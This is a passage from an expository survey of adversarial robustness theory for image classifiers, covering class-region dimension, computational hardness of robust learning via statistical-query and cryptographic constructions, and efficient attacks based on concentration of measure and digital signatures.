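The first measure equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In 10 dimensions the second neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its estimate of 500 for the network is a lower bound.

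A simplified model connects dimension to vulnerability. Replace the network's region for a class with a k-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at random in the cube, whose radii have a root-mean-square of R. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)².

For n = 3,072 and small k, this squared distance is about 500, nearly the same as between two random pictures. In a simulation with k = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues found that it fell to about 50. The corresponding distance of about 7 is still four times the largest Euclidean change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so the model reproduces the trend but not adversarial examples at the usual budget. The formula also depends on the region's size. For example, a ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions but is still about 21.6 away from a typical random picture.

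The more robust of the 18 networks had regions with fewer dimensions. As the model predicted, the search from random noise had to travel farther to reach lower-dimensional regions. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250. In one of these, people could recognise the animals in samples from the classes with the lowest values (deer, dog and horse, at 80 to 140), but almost all other samples looked like noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural classes had about 20.

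### Cause or correlation

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples cannot be solved without reducing these dimensions to human levels. Their measurements don't establish this, partly because they found the samples by altering random noise. A million pictures of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so an ordinary network's score of 3,060 means the search barely changed the noise. A robust network resists small changes, so the search has to alter the noise much more, and the samples keep less of its variety. Robustness could therefore cause the low dimension instead of the reverse. For the same reason, the correlations with dimension and with distance are not independent evidence.

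The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real test pictures, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident, so the region sampled for a robust network excludes most real photographs.

A control experiment raises further doubt about what the measure captures. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the regions for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as those for "a photo of a bedroom".

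An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite correlation. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. The study estimated a region's dimension by searching for inputs that the network classified confidently within random flat slices of the input space. The fewer dimensions a slice needs for the search to succeed, the higher the dimension of the region. More training data and wider networks raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Both studies' results can be correct, because they used different measures and confidence thresholds and tested different kinds of robustness, but together they suggest that lower dimension does not always go with greater robustness.

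The human side of the comparison is also difficult, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, not everything that people would recognise as a cat. People still recognise a cat when there is faint noise on every pixel, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make the related point that a robust classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius r around the data, and that this tube has the full dimension of the input space even if the data don't. A robust classifier has to avoid a region that extends close to the other classes, and such a region can have few dimensions.

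Adversarial training could explain the correlation, because it changes several properties of a network at once. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) searched around CIFAR-10 test pictures for the directions in which the label changes soonest, with each new direction at right angles to the previous ones. For an ordinary network, the changes to the picture needed to change its label were still hard to see after 50 directions, while for an adversarially trained one they became noticeable at about the 20th. This supports the idea that wrong labels surround photographs in many directions, and it doesn't rely on starting from noise. But adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter, so comparing trained networks cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

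A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions, without showing them any attacks, and then measure their robustness. None of the 18 networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study had dimension as a training goal. The nearest evidence concerns gradients rather than dimension. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites earlier work in which training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people made them more robust. This suggests bringing networks closer to human perception can help, but it doesn't show that dimension is the reason.

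## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently

Human vision suggests that robust classifiers for photographs exist, but learning one may take too much computing time. Bubeck and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about training data and with tasks designed so that efficient learners fail.

### Few examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time

Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, at least one of which has a robust error of at most δ. The learner tests every candidate's robustness on each training example and keeps the candidate with the fewest failures. Bubeck and colleagues prove that its robust error is at most δ + δ′, with probability at least 2/3, if m is at least a constant multiple of

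(δ + δ′)·ln N / δ′².

The proof is simplest when δ = 0. A candidate with robust error above 1% passes all m tests with probability below 0.99ᵐ. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and 70,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate passes every test is less than one in 10,000. Doubling the number of candidates requires only 69 more examples. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, so nobody could test every candidate.

Many families of tasks are continuous, so no finite list covers them exactly. The theorem still applies if a finite set of representative tasks comes close to all the others. Two tasks are close if we can turn one into the other by moving a little of the probability any distance, or all of it a short distance, though moving all of it uses up some of the robustness. When a neural network generates each class, ln N is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. For a generator with 50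 million weights and 20 layers, that is a billion, so the "relatively few" examples needed can still be a very large number.

However, the family must not be too rich. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, describe exponentially many well-separated points with arbitrary labels. Each labelling has a robust classifier, but knowing some labels does not help predict the others, so the learner needs exponentially many examples. This cannot happen when the class of candidates has a small VC dimension, since robustness then increases the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor, according to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, had already concluded from similar earlier results that any gap in difficulty between robust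 and ordinary learning must be computational.

### Learning from averages

Computational hardness is difficult to prove, so theorists usually either rely on an unproven assumption or restrict the kind of algorithm they consider. Bubeck and colleagues did both, in separate constructions. The second covers only algorithms in the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s.

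A statistical-query algorithm submits a function ψ that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and receives the average of ψ over each class, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. One query could estimate the share of cat pictures with an average brightness above ½. Anyone with about T/τ² examples can answer T such queries by computing averages.

Gradient descent falls within the model because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. Logistic regression and support vector machines also fall within it, and *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the model as covering most of the usual techniques. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and methods that solve linear equations exactly fall outside it because they use the details of particular examples.

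### Hiding the classes in a few directions

The construction starts with two random variables, A and B. A is −1 or 1, with probability ½ each. B is 0 with probability ⅔, and −√3 or √3 with probability ⅙ each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard normal variable, but every value of A is at least 0.73 from every value of B.

The two classes differ only along one hidden direction, chosen at random in n dimensions. Along it, one class follows A and the other follows B. In every perpendicular direction, both classes are standard normal. Someone who knows the hidden direction can classify an input by its position along it, and this works against any ℓ2 perturbation of size up to 0.36.

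A learner first has to find the hidden direction. With n = 10,000, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to it (the cosine of the angle is about 0.01). Along the random direction, the two classes have the same first three moments, and their average fourth powers differ by about 2 × 0.01⁴, or 0.00000002. Detecting this difference takes more than 10¹⁷ examples.

This toy version is not hard to learn, because a learner could measure the fourth moments of all combinations of coordinates, and there are only polynomially many in n. Bubeck and colleagues therefore match more moments as n grows. They take the possible values of A and B from the roots of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, a standard way to match moments. With q values, a distribution can agree with the normal one in 2q − 1 moments, but the gap between A and B shrinks to about 1/√q. To compensate, they hide k directions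 instead of one, which raises the distance between the classes to about √(k/q). They also add a little Gaussian noise, so the values are no longer exact.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. There are exponentially many sets of hidden directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For almost all of them, the answer to any given query matches the answer for pure Gaussian noise to within the allowed error τ. Each query therefore rules out only a tiny fraction of the sets, so the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if τ is far too small for a polynomial number of examples to simulate the queries. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that later work has proved this kind of hardness from matching moments, without a further technical condition, although the bounds are sometimes weaker.

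The task described so far cannot be learned efficiently even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a linear classifier can read the label from it. An attacker with a budget above ρ can overwrite this coordinate, and the learner then faces the original problem. A robust classifier ignores the extra coordinate and uses the hidden directions. In high enough dimension, it can withstand any fixed ℓ2 budget, and even one that grows almost as fast as √(ln n), though this is still small compared with the input length of about √n. A statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

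An algorithm outside the statistical-query model might still succeed, and Bubeck and colleagues say they cannot prove the task hard for all algorithms. They argue that nearest-neighbour methods probably fail too, because distances to the two classes have nearly the same distribution. They add that the only known problems with exponential statistical-query lower bounds but polynomial-time solutions involved linear equations over finite fields, which their task does not.

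### Pseudorandom strings

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead rules out every polynomial-time learner of a robust classifier, under a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. One class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of random strings.

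A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. If the generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and fewer than one random string in a billion is within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier that labels a string "generated" if it is within 50 flips of an output therefore withstands 50 flips by the attacker. But running this classifier would mean searching through the seeds, and by the definition of the generator, any efficient classifier does little better than guessing. Vulnerability therefore has a possible fifth explanation, which is that a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run.

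Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. They used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognisable. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo the product of two large primes and outputs one bit of each root. Anyone who knows the two primes can efficiently distinguish the outputs from random strings. A learner that could do so from examples would refute the standard assumption that nobody can efficiently recognise squares modulo such a product without knowing its factors. As before, an extra coordinate that reveals the label makes non-robust learning easy.

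Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. The primes help a classifier recognise an intact output, but not necessarily one the attacker has altered. The classifier could try undoing every possible set of flips, but the number of sets grows quickly. A 1,000-bit string has about 170 million sets of three flips and more than 10²³ sets of ten. Encoding each string with an error-correcting code fixes the problem, because the added redundancy lets a decoder undo the attacker's changes. Bubeck and colleagues accepted the correction in the published version of their paper.

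### Nonexistent, too slow to run, or too hard to learn

With error-correcting codes, Degwekar and colleagues built simpler tasks that separate the ways robust classification can fail. Their basic example uses a pseudorandom function F, which assigns a bit to every string x. Anyone with the secret key can compute F easily, but without the key its values look like coin tosses. Each input has two parts:

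- a first bit that states the label;
- an encoding of x followed by F(x) for one class, or by the opposite of F(x) for the other.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit. The attacker can overwrite that bit and flip up to an eighth of the encoded bits. A classifier with the key decodes the second part, computes F(x) and compares it with the decoded bit, so it is both efficient and robust. A learner without the key would have to predict F on strings it has never seen, which is infeasible. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption for most of cryptography.

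If a completely random function g replaces F, no short key exists. A robust classifier could still store a table of all the values of g, but no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. This result needs no unproven assumption. However, producing examples also requires computing g. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this drawback with a variant based on one-way permutations.

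| Task | Does a robust classifier exist? | Does one run efficiently? | Can one be learned efficiently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes with means 4 apart, budget of 2 | no | no | no |
| Encodings of x and g(x), with g random | yes | no | no |
| Encodings of x and F(x), with F pseudorandom | yes | yes | no |
| Two concentric spheres | yes | yes | yes |

In the task with F, the attack adds little to the difficulty. The task's designer included the answer in each input, and the attacker erases it, leaving a problem that was already hard. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another task in which the attacker's changes do cause the difficulty.

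That task uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings in which the bitwise sum of any two members is also a member. One class consists of the code's strings and the other of the same strings with every bit flipped. From enough examples, a learner can work out the whole code by solving linear equations, and can then generate new examples of both classes. But if the attacker flips a few random bits, the equations become unreliable, and the learner has to solve learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. A secret trapdoor allows an efficient classifier to withstand about √k flips in strings of 8k bits (for example, about 100 flips in 80,000 bits). If the code has no trapdoor and the attacker can flip a tenth of the bits, a robust classifier still exists, but under a stronger conjecture no robust classifier runs efficiently.

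### Either robust classifiers or new cryptography

Cryptography can make robust learning hard. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that a certain kind of hardness in robust learning would yield cryptography. Suppose that a classifier with a robust error of at most 10% exists, but that an efficient attacker can alter inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier labels more than 60% of them correctly. Then one-way functions exist. The proof compares the altered inputs of the two classes:

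1. The robust classifier labels at least 90% of the altered inputs in each class correctly. The two distributions of altered inputs are therefore far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 0.8.
2. No efficient algorithm can reliably tell them apart, since such an algorithm would be a learned classifier that withstands the attack.
3. By a known theorem, two distributions that we can sample efficiently, and that are far apart but hard to distinguish, are enough to build a one-way function.

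One-way functions in turn provide secret-key encryption. With some further properties, the task would also provide a weak form of public-key encryption. The "win-win" is that either we can learn a robust classifier quickly or we get a new source of cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification yielded encryption. Their optimistic reading is that robust classifiers for natural tasks, where they exist, can be learned efficiently and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

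The theorem gives only limited support to this optimism, because it requires a single attacker that defeats all efficiently learned classifiers without looking at them. Real attackers usually tailor their changes to one classifier. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against tailored attacks would also yield one-way functions, so robust learning on photographs could be hard in that sense without yielding any cryptography. The argument that a one-way function based on photographs would be surprising is also weak, because most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, and only the source would be unexpected.

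### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Alternatively, researchers may be searching among classifiers that are too simple. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with labels of +1 and −1, where each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 coordinates, a classifier that outputs the sign of their sum errs on about 0.003% of inputs. The sum is typically about 800 in the right direction, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can shift it by 20,000.

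Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable to this attack. But a slightly more complex classifier can undo all of the attacker's changes by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding, so its robust error is also 0.003%.

Among linear classifiers, the example produces a conflict between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds three coordinates is right 51.5% of the time without an attack, but only 13% of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues traced such a conflict to the data, but here the restriction to linear classifiers causes it. The conflict seen in trained networks could likewise come from their design.

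Rounding is an easy fix, but Nakkiran shows that some tasks don't have one. In a second example, the input consists of a random bit string z and a faint coordinate that reveals g(z), where g is a random function. This resembles the task with g in the table, and a robust classifier needs exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that g could instead be a function that is just too hard for networks of the size now in use. An ordinary classifier can rely on the faint coordinate, which is "easy but fragile", while a robust one has to compute g(z) from z. This may be the most plausible link to photographs, where a network could pick up faint textures without learning to recognise an animal's shape.

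### Hardness on more natural tasks

An obvious objection is that all these tasks were designed to be hard. Nakkiran removes the conspicuous coordinate in a version where every coordinate has the same distribution. But the tasks still contain secret keys, random functions or hidden directions, and there is no evidence that photographs do. Bubeck and colleagues call a hardness result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and add that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

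The constructions also give a result too strong to describe existing image classifiers. In them, an efficient learner does no better than guessing under attack, but the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard labels almost 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, where guessing would give 10%. If computing time limits these models, it must do so more gradually than the theorems describe.

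Half-spaces are a more natural test. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that efficient algorithms can learn half-spaces robustly against attacks in any ℓp distance when the only errors in the training labels are random. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) proves that when the label errors are arbitrary and the learner must output a half-space, ℓ∞ attacks make the problem computationally harder than ℓ2 attacks do. However, learning half-spaces with arbitrary label errors and arbitrary data is already intractable without an attacker, so the result does not show that robustness makes an easy problem hard.

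More recent work assumes well-behaved data and finds that robust learning takes little or no extra computation. The standard method for learning a half-space from Gaussian data with arbitrary label errors fits a polynomial and outputs its sign. Lange and Vasilyan point out that the resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates flips whenever one of them crosses zero. An attacker who can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.05 can change this sign on 98% of Gaussian inputs, compared with at most 4% for a half-space. Lange and Vasilyan constrain the polynomial and then smooth the resulting classifier, which makes it robust in about the same running time as the best ordinary method.

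In November 2026, Lange and colleagues extended this to all classifiers where the probability that an input lies within r of the boundary is at most Kr, for every r. K is a constant for half-spaces and balls, and at most about n^(1/4) for convex sets. Their algorithm uses Gaussian data to learn a classifier whose ordinary error is within ε of the best in this class. An attacker who can move each input by up to r can change the classifier's output on at most a constant multiple of Kr of the inputs.

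The main difficulty is that computing how much a polynomial can vary within distance r of an input is intractable in general. Their solution, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed, adds an extra variable a that stands for distance. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that rises at least as fast when a increases as it can when x moves in any direction. Moving x by up to r then changes Q by no more than raising or lowering a by r would, so Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) bracket every value an attacker can reach. (The actual algorithm enforces this condition only approximately.)

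For small budgets, the running time is n to a power of roughly K²/ε². This is hardly practical, since the exponent is about 100 for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, but it nearly matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning the same class without robustness. On Gaussian data, then, robustness adds little to the computation needed to learn these classifiers. The most closely related recent hardness result, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026), also concerns half-spaces, but it compares the learner with the best half-space under random noise rather than under attack.

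These findings are compatible with the hidden-direction task, because its inputs are Gaussian in every direction except the relatively few hidden ones. Robust learning can therefore be intractable even when the data differ from a Gaussian in only a few directions. Photographs differ from Gaussian data in far more ways, and nobody has shown whether any of these differences makes robust learning intractable.

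## Attackers with limited computing time

Limits on computing time apply to attackers as well as learners. If finding an adversarial example takes longer than anyone can wait, its existence does little harm. Encryption with a key shorter than the message relies on the same protection. An attacker with unlimited time could recover the message by trying all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key, but at a billion billion keys per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Garg and colleagues ask whether a classifier could also be vulnerable to an attacker with unlimited time but safe in practice.

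How much limited computing time weakens an attacker depends on the data. When the coordinates of an input are independent and the attacker may change only a limited number of them, a fast attacker usually does almost as well as one with unlimited computing time. But in a task that Garg and colleagues built from digital signatures, an unlimited attacker defeats a classifier against which a fast attacker achieves almost nothing.

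### The rules of the attack game

A game between a challenger and an attacker defines computational robustness. The challenger trains a classifier h and draws a fresh input x with label y. The attacker receives x and y, can use h freely and draw more labelled examples, and then submits an input x′.

An attacker who submits x unchanged wins if h(x) ≠ y. One who changes x to x′ wins if x′ is within the budget r and h gives it a wrong label. The classifier may also output a symbol, ⋆, to signal that it has detected tampering. This counts as a loss for the attacker if the input was altered. If it wasn't, ⋆ counts as an ordinary error, because otherwise the attacker could never win against a classifier that rejected everything.

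The classifier is computationally robust with error at most R if no polynomial-time attacker wins with probability above R plus a negligible amount. (The printed definition lacks the plus sign, but the proofs use it.) An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k. Polynomial time only makes sense for inputs of growing length, so the definition covers a family of tasks, one for each n. If the challenger's steps are fast, anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning at a rate above R.

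The game compares h(x′) with the original label, as in the corrupted-instance definition. The attacks on product distributions use the error-region definition and assume the attacker can also look up the true label of any input.

### Searching one coordinate at a time

For product distributions under Hamming distance, the concentration theorems put an error within about √n changes of almost every input, but they don't show where it is, and guessing doesn't work. Suppose the input is again a string of 10,000 coin tosses, and the classifier errs on strings with at most 4,883 ones. A string with 5,000 ones is 117 flips from an error, but an attacker who flips 117 random bits reaches an error only if all of them were ones, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁵.

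In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a classifier's errors. It relies on a property they call computational concentration of measure. This means that, for any set E of moderate probability, a fast algorithm can start from a random input and find a nearby member of E, using only random samples and a test for membership in E.

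The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. Let p be the probability that an input is an error if its first i coordinates have the values the attacker has settled on and the rest are random. At the start, p equals η. Once the attacker has settled every coordinate, p is 1 if the result is an error and 0 if it isn't. At any stage, the attacker can estimate p by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counting the errors. The attacker then applies these rules, with a small threshold τ:

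- If some value of the next coordinate would raise p by at least τ, write in the value that raises it most.
- If no value would do so, but the existing value would lower p by τ or more, replace it with the best available value.
- Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

If the attacker knows p exactly, the proof takes three steps:

1. Only the coordinates left alone can lower p, and each changes it by less than τ. A random value of an independent coordinate leaves p the same on average, and the attacker has removed only the largest falls, so these coordinates don't lower p on average.
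2. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sequence of such small steps can drift. The probability that n of them add up to a fall of η or more is at most exp(−η²/(2nτ²)). Unless that happens, p ends above 0, so it must be 1.
3. Each change leaves p higher by at least τ, on average, than leaving that coordinate alone would have. Since p can rise by at most 1 − η in total, the average number of changes is less than 1/τ.

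A threshold τ of about η/√n therefore gives a high chance of success with a number of changes of order √n. After allowing for errors in the estimates of p, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that the attacker can reach a robust error of 1 − γ with an average of at most

(2/η)·√(n·ln(2/γ))

changes. With a million coordinates and η = 10%, an average of about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the coordinates, is enough for 99% robust error. The existential bound, which ignores computing time, needs about 2,630.

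The method comes from research on collective coin-tossing, in which n people each send a message to produce a shared random bit, and an attacker tries to fix that bit by corrupting about √n of the people. When the method is applied to a classifier, the bit represents whether the classifier errs.

### When errors are rare

The factor of 1/η makes the bound useless for accurate classifiers. With n = 10,000 and η = 1%, it allows about 46,000 changes, more than four times the number of coordinates. In general, the bound gives no useful guarantee once η falls to about 1/√n. The attack itself is part of the problem, because with a threshold τ of 0.001, the attacker will ignore a coordinate that takes p from 0.0001 to zero.

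Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, fixed this by measuring changes in p as ratios. The attacker changes a coordinate if some value would multiply p by at least e^λ, or if the existing value would divide p by at least e^λ, where λ is a small number. A coordinate left unchanged therefore shrinks p by less than a factor of e^λ and cannot reduce it to zero. Since p must end at 0 or 1, it always ends at 1, provided the attacker knows its exact value at every step.

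To count the changes, follow ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/η) and ends at 0. Each change lowers it by at least λ, compared with leaving the coordinate alone. Left to themselves, the coordinates can push it up a little, because rises and falls that cancel in p don't quite cancel in its logarithm. (If p rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends 1% lower.) This effect is at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. If T is the average number of changes, then

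λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/η),

and the best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n·ln(1/η)). With n = 10,000 and η = 1%, the attacker needs at most 304 changes on average, or 3% of the coordinates. Talagrand's inequality gave the same number as the budget for 99% robust error, although there it was a cap on the changes to each input rather than an average.

A real attacker has to estimate p by sampling, and estimating a probability of one in a million takes millions of samples. Etesami and colleagues therefore let the attacker give up if p falls too far below η, and they use Azuma's inequality again to show that p rarely falls that far. The final algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/η and 1/γ. Its budget is a constant multiple of √(n·ln(1/(ηγ))), which matches the existential bound up to the constant.

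The improvement matters because standard learning algorithms can reach error rates far below 1/√n. But the running time still grows with 1/η. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, 99% of inputs are within 712 changes of an error, but an attacker who tests random inputs would need about 10²⁰ of them to find one. On product distributions, this kind of attack allows computational robustness only when errors are too rare to find by chance. An attacker who can inspect the classifier's internal workings might not need to sample at all.

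Etesami and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can succeed on every error region if it tests only inputs close to x or chooses all its test inputs in advance. Each test requires the true label of a mostly random input, which could be hard to obtain. An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's output doesn't need true labels, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also works for this goal.

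### Training sets and other distances

The same search applies to training sets, with each of the m examples as one coordinate. The earlier theorem about replacing a few hundred correctly labelled examples assumed an attacker who sees the whole training set first. The new attacker decides about each example after seeing only the ones before it, so it can attack while the data arrive. It still makes on the order of √m replacements, all correctly labelled. However, estimating p now requires running the learning algorithm on many randomly completed training sets. That takes polynomial time if the learner does, but it would take a great deal of computation for a large network.

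Etesami and colleagues also cover Gaussian inputs when the budget limits the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. They represent each Gaussian coordinate by the number of heads in n coin tosses, run the attack on the resulting n² tosses, and convert back. Flipping one toss moves a coordinate by 2/√n, and the attack flips on the order of n tosses, so the total change is on the order of √n. For comparison, the absolute values of a typical input's coordinates add up to about 0.8n. Etesami and colleagues point out that the attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

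If the coordinates depend on one another, the algorithm still works for an attacker who intervenes while the input is being generated, because the later coordinates then adapt to the earlier changes. An attacker who receives a finished input has to adjust the later coordinates too. If one part of the input has to match another, changing the first part means computing the right change to the second, which can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic scheme.

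### A signature attached to every input

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of the private signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. An attacker with limited computing time cannot sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one passes the check.

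Garg and colleagues start with any task and any classifier h that has a low ordinary error η and many adversarial examples. In their first attempt, they attach a short signature to every input x. A new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input by outputting ⋆ if it isn't. An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the classifier either rejects the input or gives the same label as before. An attacker who changes x must forge a signature for the altered version. An attacker with limited computing time therefore wins with probability at most η plus a negligible amount. An unlimited attacker can find an adversarial example for h and forge its signature by exhaustive search. This takes only a few more changes than attacking h alone, because the signature is short.

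This attempt has two flaws. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but a learner normally receives only examples. If the learner could also receive extra information, the problem would be trivial, because that information could be a robust classifier. Second, nobody can generate new examples without the secret signing key, and tasks in learning theory are usually more convincing if anyone can sample from them.

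Both flaws disappear if each input gets a new pair of keys and includes its verification key. The learner no longer needs a key in advance, and anyone can generate examples by creating new keys. But an attacker could replace the included key with one whose signing key they know, and sign whatever they like. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the verification key with an error-correcting code, so the classifier recovers the original key even if the attacker makes every change allowed to the encoded key.

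Suppose that x has 1,000 bits, that h has adversarial examples within 20 flips, and that signatures have 256 bits. Suppose also that the encoded key has 100,000 bits and that the code corrects up to 10,000 errors. An attacker with unlimited computing time then needs at most 276 flips, while an attacker with limited time fails even with 10,000, which is ten times the number of bits in x.

The protection comes entirely from rejecting altered inputs. A single accidental flip in x makes the signature invalid, so the classifier rejects the input, even if h would have labeled it correctly. An attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from working needs just one flip. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some systems, such as those that read traffic signs, must always output a label.

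### A version that always answers

For these cases, they built a second task whose label is always 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded string x, an encoded verification key, and n copies of a short string s, which is a valid signature of x if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid.

An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires writing one valid signature, which a limited attacker cannot do. The classifier makes no ordinary errors, and its robust error against limited attackers is negligible. An unlimited attacker can forge a signature and write it over one copy, so every input labelled 0 has an adversarial example. No input labelled 1 has one, so the information-theoretic robust error is one half, the same as for random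 guessing. With 10,000 copies of 256 bits each, plus 10,000 bits each for the encoded string and the encoded key, an input has 2.58 million bits, and the unlimited attacker changes at most 256 of them.

However, a slightly different classifier withstands both kinds of attacker. It takes a majority vote over the copies and outputs 1 if more than half are valid. If the code corrects up to 1,000 errors and the budget is 1,000 flips, the attacker can alter at most 1,000 of the 10,000 copies, so the vote is always correct. The majority vote runs as fast as the original rule. The theorem is correct about the classifier that Garg and colleagues chose, but solving this task robustly doesn't require cryptography.

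### When the true labels are themselves robust

A more convincing example would be a task on which every classifier fails against attackers with unlimited computing time, but some classifier withstands attackers with limited time. Garg and colleagues explain that no such task exists if the attacker's changes never alter the true label, because the function that always returns the true label is then robust against any attacker.

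They therefore restrict the question to classifiers that a fast learner can produce. They apply the signature construction to a task that fast learners cannot learn robustly, such as those of Bubeck and colleagues or of Degwekar and colleagues. Take the task in which the first bit states the label and the rest hides it behind a pseudorandom function. A fast learner can read the first bit and check that a signature covers the whole input. This classifier withstands limited attackers, while an unlimited attacker flips the first bit and forges a new signature. Any other classifier that a fast learner could find also fails against unlimited attackers. (Garg and colleagues put its robust error at nearly 1, but with two equally common labels it can be as low as one half, because a classifier that ignores its input is right half the time.)

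The gap matters in this example because a fast learner can achieve only computational robustness. The majority-vote objection does not apply, since the information-theoretically robust classifier requires a secret key that nobody can learn from the examples. But the example has two artificial features, a label that the attacker can erase and a signature that makes the erasure detectable.

### A gap requires hard problems

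Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that a fast learner produces classifiers with noticeably lower robust error against limited attackers than against unlimited ones, and that generating examples and checking distances are both fast. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, must be hard on average. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only implies that some instances are hard.

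The proof turns the attack game into a generator of puzzles:

1. Draw a training set, run the learner to obtain h, and draw a labelled input (x, y).
2. Write the question "is there an x′ within the budget such that h(x′) ≠ y?" as a logical formula. A solution to the formula is an adversarial example.
3. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but a fast algorithm finds one with probability at most α, because it would otherwise be a better attacker than the game allows.
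4. Bundle many such formulas together to widen the gap.

For example, if α is 10% and β is 50%, one could bundle 1,000 formulas and ask for solutions to at least 300 of them. About 500 have solutions, so the bundle is almost always solvable. A fast algorithm that could reliably solve such bundles would also solve single formulas more than 10% of the time, which step 3 rules out. Further bundling reduces a fast algorithm's chance of success to almost nothing while leaving the puzzles solvable.

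This kind of hardness might still be too weak to build cryptography on. A one-way function lets someone create a hard puzzle along with its solution, while the generator here produces puzzles without knowing the solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap in robustness would yield one-way functions, which their own construction needs. (For the shortest signatures, it needs especially strong ones.)

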